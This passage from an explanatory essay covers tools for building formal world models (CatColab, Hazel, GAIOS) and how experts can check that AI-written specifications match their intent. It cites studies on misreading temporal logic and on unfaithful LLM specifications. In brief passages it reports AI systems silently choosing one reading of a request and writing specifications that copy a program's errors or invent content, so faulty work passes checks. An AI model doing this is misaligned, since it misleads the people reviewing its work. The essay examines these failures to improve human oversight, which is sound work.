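If a language model can write a schema and suggest its rules, domain experts could perhaps work only in ordinary language, without learning any notation. On this view, a formal model matters only because it serves some purpose that people can test without inspecting the model. If it passes the test, nobody needs to care how an AI system built it or how untidy it is. CatColab's restrictions would then affect only the AI.

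The CatColab team replies that this misses much of the point of formal models, even if it turns out to be feasible. Building a model forces people to sharpen their ideas and gives them something exact to discuss. If they hand over the task, they lose some of their own ability to reason about the system. The team also thinks people catch fewer mistakes when they only review a model, because reviewing is passive and often boring.

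This argument is good for scientists, who aim to understand something, but less persuasive for a planner who just wants medicines to arrive on time. For safety guarantees, the stronger objection is that the outside test may miss an error for years. Errors in a sales forecast soon show up, but a grid model that is wrong about a once-in-20-years failure may pass every available test for 19 years. Somebody then has to examine the assumptions directly, and a description in ordinary language helps only if it matches the formal model.

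The two sides disagree about whether anybody should look at the formal version as well as the plain-language one, but their positions may be closer than they sound. The Topos Institute also wants people to contribute to CatColab in plain language if they prefer it, and Petrinaut's assistant explains nets in words.

### Hazel and unfinished programs

People who work on the formal version spend most of their time with an incomplete model. Many programming tools give little help at that stage, because a missing or mistaken part can stop the whole program from running. Hazel avoids this with typed holes, which are placeholders for unwritten code. A hole's type is the kind of value that belongs there, which Hazel works out from the surrounding code.

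Suppose a user writing the infection rate has got as far as 0.003 × S × □. Hazel shows that the hole (□) needs a number. If S is 99, it also runs the unfinished expression and displays 0.297 × □. If the user enters a word instead of a number, Hazel marks the error there and keeps checking and running the rest. A grid engineer who didn't yet know how much generation the relays would disconnect could likewise leave a hole for the figure and still run every calculation that doesn't depend on it.

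This also helps when an AI agent edits the program. Hazel can give the agent the type a hole requires and relevant definitions from elsewhere in the program, then return any type errors for the agent to correct. Blinn, Li and colleagues tested this on small web applications in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (2024) and found that the type definitions were particularly useful to the language model. A person and an agent can also work on different parts at once, because a half-finished edit by one doesn't stop Hazel from checking the other's work. But types catch only some errors. Hazel would accept 0.03 in place of 0.003, because both are numbers.

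Hazel is open source, runs in a browser and predates Safeguarded AI. Its users appear to be mainly programming researchers and students. A biologist would have to learn to program in it or rely on an agent, so Hazel's methods may reach domain experts sooner through other tools.

### GAIOS and shared work

GAIOS is meant to hold the models that people make with the other tools. Ink & Switch is basing it on Patchwork, an earlier workspace in which users can adapt the software as well as the documents. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes its two main components, Automerge and Keyhive. Automerge stores the documents and their history. It lets several people edit their own copies, even offline, and merges the changes so that everyone ends up with the same version. Keyhive uses cryptography to control who can see or change each document. Ink & Switch has designed a share menu for it that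 is meant to make sharing feel like inviting a colleague to an online document.

History matters more when some of the editors are AI agents. Ink & Switch wrote on the funding site Manifund that it was drawn to the programme because Dalrymple recognised that work with untrusted collaborators requires version control and a history people can review. If an agent changes the cooling rate in a grid model, an engineer should be able to find the change and reverse it. Merging gives everyone the same model, but that model can be wrong, as when one person converts its rates from daily to hourly while another enters a new daily rate.

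CatColab already stores its documents in Automerge. The combination has had problems, including a bug that prevented some documents from opening until Ink & Switch helped fix it. GAIOS was less mature when Ink & Switch introduced it in late 2025. Keyhive could block unauthorised access over the network, but end-to-end encryption and part of the system for withdrawing permissions were unfinished. Ink & Switch promised to share the source code during the following year.

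Ink & Switch uses Patchwork for much of its own work, but it has not mentioned in its announcements any domain expert outside the programme who has built a model in Patchwork or GAIOS. Writing on Manifund about the programme's ambitious goals, it said that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome", though it still expected to deliver useful open-source components.

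## How can an expert tell whether the formal version says what they meant?

A proof checker can confirm that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification says what the expert meant. In *Intent Formalization*, a survey of ways to turn what users want into checkable statements, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Software can make that judgement easier.

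Even a short request can have two meanings. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. An AI system will usually pick one meaning without mentioning the other.

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts all correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. An incomplete specification is more dangerous than an unsound one, because a harmful system can satisfy it.

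### A frequency that keeps leaving its band

Suppose a grid engineer wants the frequency to return to its band, 49.5 to 50.5 Hz, within 60 seconds of leaving it. An AI assistant writes this in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements that change over time:

G(|f−50| > 0.5 → F[0,60] |f−50| ≤ 0.5)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, and |f−50| is its distance from 50. G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F[0,60] means "at some moment in the next 60 seconds". So whenever the frequency is outside the band, it must be inside at some moment in the next 60 seconds.

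One moment is enough. The frequency could spend 59 seconds outside the band, one second inside, another 59 outside and so on forever. This satisfies the formula, although the grid is outside its limits 98% of the time. The engineer presumably wanted the frequency to come back and stay, which the following version requires:

G(|f−50| > 0.5 → F[0,60] G[0,300] |f−50| ≤ 0.5)

G[0,300] means "at every moment in the next 300 seconds", so the frequency has to return to the band within 60 seconds and then stay there for five minutes. The five minutes were not in the original request. If the inner G had no time limit, the frequency would have to stay in the band forever, and a second power station failure a year later would violate the specification however well the grid coped. Even with the limit, a second failure four minutes after the recovery may count as a violation, and the engineer has to decide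 whether it should.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with dialysis machines. One kind of requirement was that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped", but the logic described only the machine's current state, so it could only approximate "remains stopped".

### An epidemic that needs no infected people

World models can contain mistakes that are just as easy to miss. Suppose a draft of the epidemic net omits the arrow from infected into the infection transition, so that infection takes one token from susceptible and puts one into infected. A transition's rate depends only on the places it takes tokens from, so infections now occur at 0.003·S per day, however many people are infected. An expert could overlook the mistake because the diagram is now a chain from susceptible to infected to recovered, which is how many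 people would describe an epidemic.

| Susceptible (S) | Infected (I) | New infections per day, correct net | New infections per day, faulty net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.27 |

The mistake shows up in the second row, where nobody is infected, but not in the most natural test, one patient among 100 people. An epidemiologist can judge the second row without knowing any notation, by asking whether anybody should catch the disease when nobody has it. For flu in an isolated group, the answer is no. For a disease that people catch from contaminated water, it could be yes, and the "faulty" net might then be the better model. Software can find the cases where two nets give different results, but somebody who knows the disease has to say which net is right.

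### How well people read and write formal statements

Learning the notation may not be enough for experts to find such mistakes, because even trained people often misread it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language above that has no time limits. They began after a roboticist introducing the logic in a talk made a mistake that nobody in a partly knowledgeable audience seemed to notice.

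Greenman and colleagues tested 57 students taking a logic course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and later another 11 students. Both groups of students got 47% of translations from English into logic wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. From logic into English, the error rates were lower, at 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. When writing formulas, participants most often left out an "always". A few thought that "eventually the light is always on" ruled out any flickering beforehand. Someone with that habit might well approve the first frequency formula.

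*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports similar mistakes among users of a later online tutor. About 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong, even though the questions were multiple-choice or yes/no. In nearly a quarter of the wrong answers, the user thought a formula was stricter than it was.

Most of these people were students or researchers with some training in logic. For *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) also recruited from the general public. Their 62 participants looked at a map for a simple game of capture the flag and a specification limiting how a robot team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

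Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference, although people preferred the English version. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

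In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some of the 55 participants had to construct example runs before answering. They had to produce three winning runs to call a specification valid, or one losing run to call it invalid. Overall accuracy was 65% with only two possible answers, and constructing runs made no significant difference, with or without feedback on whether the runs met the specification. However, the researchers counted an answer as wrong if a participant in the feedback group gave up and guessed, which may have hidden some benefit.

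A grid engineer knows far more about grids than these volunteers knew about the game, which should help but can also mislead. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z reasoned less strictly when a statement was about real things. An engineer who expects the frequency to settle after a disturbance may likewise assume a formula requires this when it doesn't.

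### Patterns and restricted English

Specification patterns are templates that each pair a common kind of requirement with a formula, so people have to work with less notation. In the tutor's version of one pattern, "Whenever A holds, eventually B will hold" corresponds to G(A → F B).

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in restricted English with fixed slots for the condition, component, timing and response. For example, an engineer could write that whenever the frequency is out of band, the grid shall within 60 seconds satisfy "frequency in band". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and explains its meaning in words and diagrams.

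Templates prevent many slips, such as a missing "always", but they can still produce a requirement that allows the frequency to flicker in and out of the band. "Within 60 seconds" is satisfied by a single moment in the band, which is harder to notice in the English than in the formula. The engineer has to realise that the frequency must also stay there. Evidence on FRET comes mainly from case studies, which show what engineers can express with it rather than how often they misunderstand the result.

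### How faithful are AI translations?

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary language into a formal statement. This spares the expert most of the formal writing, but the statement may not be faithful to the original. Researchers measure faithfulness by asking people to compare the statement with the intended meaning, or by running test cases with known answers. Where neither is practical, they use indirect signs, such as whether a translation back into English resembles the original.

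In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications for 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A specification counted as correct if it compiled and passed the benchmark's tests for soundness and completeness. Between 59% and 64% met these criteria on the first attempt. The rate was 72% to 74% for the basic tasks and 41% to 52% for the advanced ones. Some of the failures may have been correct specifications that the benchmark couldn't evaluate.

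They also tested whether asking questions first would help. A language model put up to ten questions to a simulated developer, then wrote a clearer description for translation into Lean. The success rate changed by between −4.2 and +6.3 percentage points, depending on the models and the number of questions allowed, and none of the changes was statistically conclusive. Clarification did this poorly even though the simulated developer could see the correct specification, whereas a real expert would have to work out the answers. So even when an expert gives the right answer, the detail can still be lost in translation into the formal language.

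The AI may also copy an existing mistake into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a written requirement and a program that may not meet it, and asked them to write a specification for checking the program. For the 903 faulty programs, a faithful specification should have made verification fail.

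Only 24% to 26% of the faulty programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't classify a third of GPT-5.5's specifications with their tests and had switched off the models' extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax far more often than a smaller model (81% versus 54%), but its share of faithful specifications was only slightly higher.

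Most unfaithful specifications still failed verification, though for the wrong reason. The dangerous cases were the 33 in which GPT-5.5's specification let a faulty program pass. In 27 of these, the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak to rule the mistake out. An assistant given both an engineer's description and an old grid model could similarly copy the old model's errors into the new one.

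*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports the test closest to a planner's work. Language models turned 405 questions about data into formal descriptions of what-if analyses. Two people compared each of the 1,215 results with the intended analysis and found 52% correct without repair. Some of the others ran normally but produced wrong outputs, which a planner might not notice. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models oversimplified requirements or invented content.

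Newer models will probably score higher. But all these tests use short, self-contained tasks, whereas a world model of a grid or a supply chain contains many assumptions that nobody has written down.

### Ways to check a draft

The simplest check is to translate the formal statement back into plain language. This reveals gross errors, such as a wrong number or a reversed condition. But an accurate translation of the first frequency formula would be that the frequency "will be back in its band at some point within 60 seconds", which sounds like what the engineer asked for. The AI system doing the translation should receive only the formula, because it may simply repeat the original request if it has access to it.

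A picture may work better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) discuss combining written explanations with timelines for people who don't know the logic. A timeline on which the frequency repeatedly left its band would make the problem obvious, but only if the software drew that timeline.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that produces examples for a formula. Users write a formula, inspect the examples, and revise the formula if they notice that it differs from what they meant. The researchers developed the tool for engineers new to temporal logic, but also found it useful for correcting their own drafts.

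#### Examples that separate two meanings

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, has a language model write several candidate programs for the same request. It then finds inputs for which the programs give different outputs and asks the user about those, so the user never has to read the code. If the request is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep repeated elements.

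In a study with 15 professional developers, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and reported less mental effort with it. The study was small, the tasks came from programming benchmarks and the participants could all program, but the method should still suit domain experts because its questions are about concrete results. For the frequency requirement, software could draw one curve that returns and stays and another that keeps leaving, then ask the engineer which they would accept.

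Software can rerun approved examples whenever a person or an AI agent changes the net. For example, if the epidemiologist has confirmed that no infections should occur when nobody is infected, the software can check that this is still true after each change.

Software can also alter an approved example and check that the specification rejects the altered version. Lahiri reports that this kind of test exposed a mistake in a specification that GPT-4 had written for the same shared-elements task. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong". It required every element in the result to appear in both lists, but not every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty result would always pass.

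#### Counterexamples, simulations and data

If a system fails verification, the verifier can often produce a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the specification. The counterexample doesn't show whether the fault is in the system, the specification or the model. Suppose the verifier finds a run in which a second power station fails four minutes after the frequency recovers from the first failure. The engineer might improve the controller, relax the five-minute rule or, if two failures couldn't happen so close together, correct the model.

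Simulated runs can reveal mistakes even when nobody has written a specification. If one person among 100 is infected at the start, the correct epidemic net predicts a peak of about 30 infected people after roughly 27 days. In the faulty net, no more than three people are ever infected at the same time, yet almost everybody eventually catches the disease. An epidemiologist would probably find that strange. But a simulation only helps if the expert has some idea of what should happen and somebody chooses starting conditions that expose the mistake.

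After deployment, software can compare the model's predictions with incoming data. With 90 susceptible and 10 infected people, the two nets predict 2.7 and 0.27 new infections a day, so a few days of case counts would probably distinguish them. Data help less with rare events, such as the grid relays tripping. They also can't show that a specification is wrong, because a specification describes what people want to happen rather than what does happen.

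### Will people approve whatever the AI proposes?

All of these checks except the comparison with data depend on someone being willing to reject a specification. There is good reason to doubt that people will do so often enough. In the capture-the-flag experiment, participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed their team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Those specifications came without a fluent explanation from an assistant, which might have made participants even less likely to reject them.

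Looking for more information doesn't necessarily help. In one experiment, people judging AI answers became more confident in them after doing research online, even when the answers were wrong. Favourable ratings are weak evidence too. *SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The AI's specifications may have been that good, or the students may have missed their faults.

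TiCoder's users, however, rejected wrong results much more reliably once they had concrete cases to judge. In another experiment, people who saw an AI system's criticisms of a summary found about 50% more flaws than they had found unaided. People do catch mistakes, but how often depends heavily on what the software shows them.

This may explain why examples helped TiCoder's users but not the participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment. Hurley's participants had to think of a losing run themselves, which is hard for somebody who believes the specification is valid. TiCoder's users only had to judge a revealing case that the tool had found. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Siu and colleagues make a related proposal to show people several specifications and ask which one is right, so that they have no single draft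 to approve.

Both methods need at least one alternative that differs from the draft where the draft is wrong. If every version of a grid model that an AI system writes leaves out the relays, the versions will all give the same result for a power station failure, so the software won't prompt the engineer to check it.
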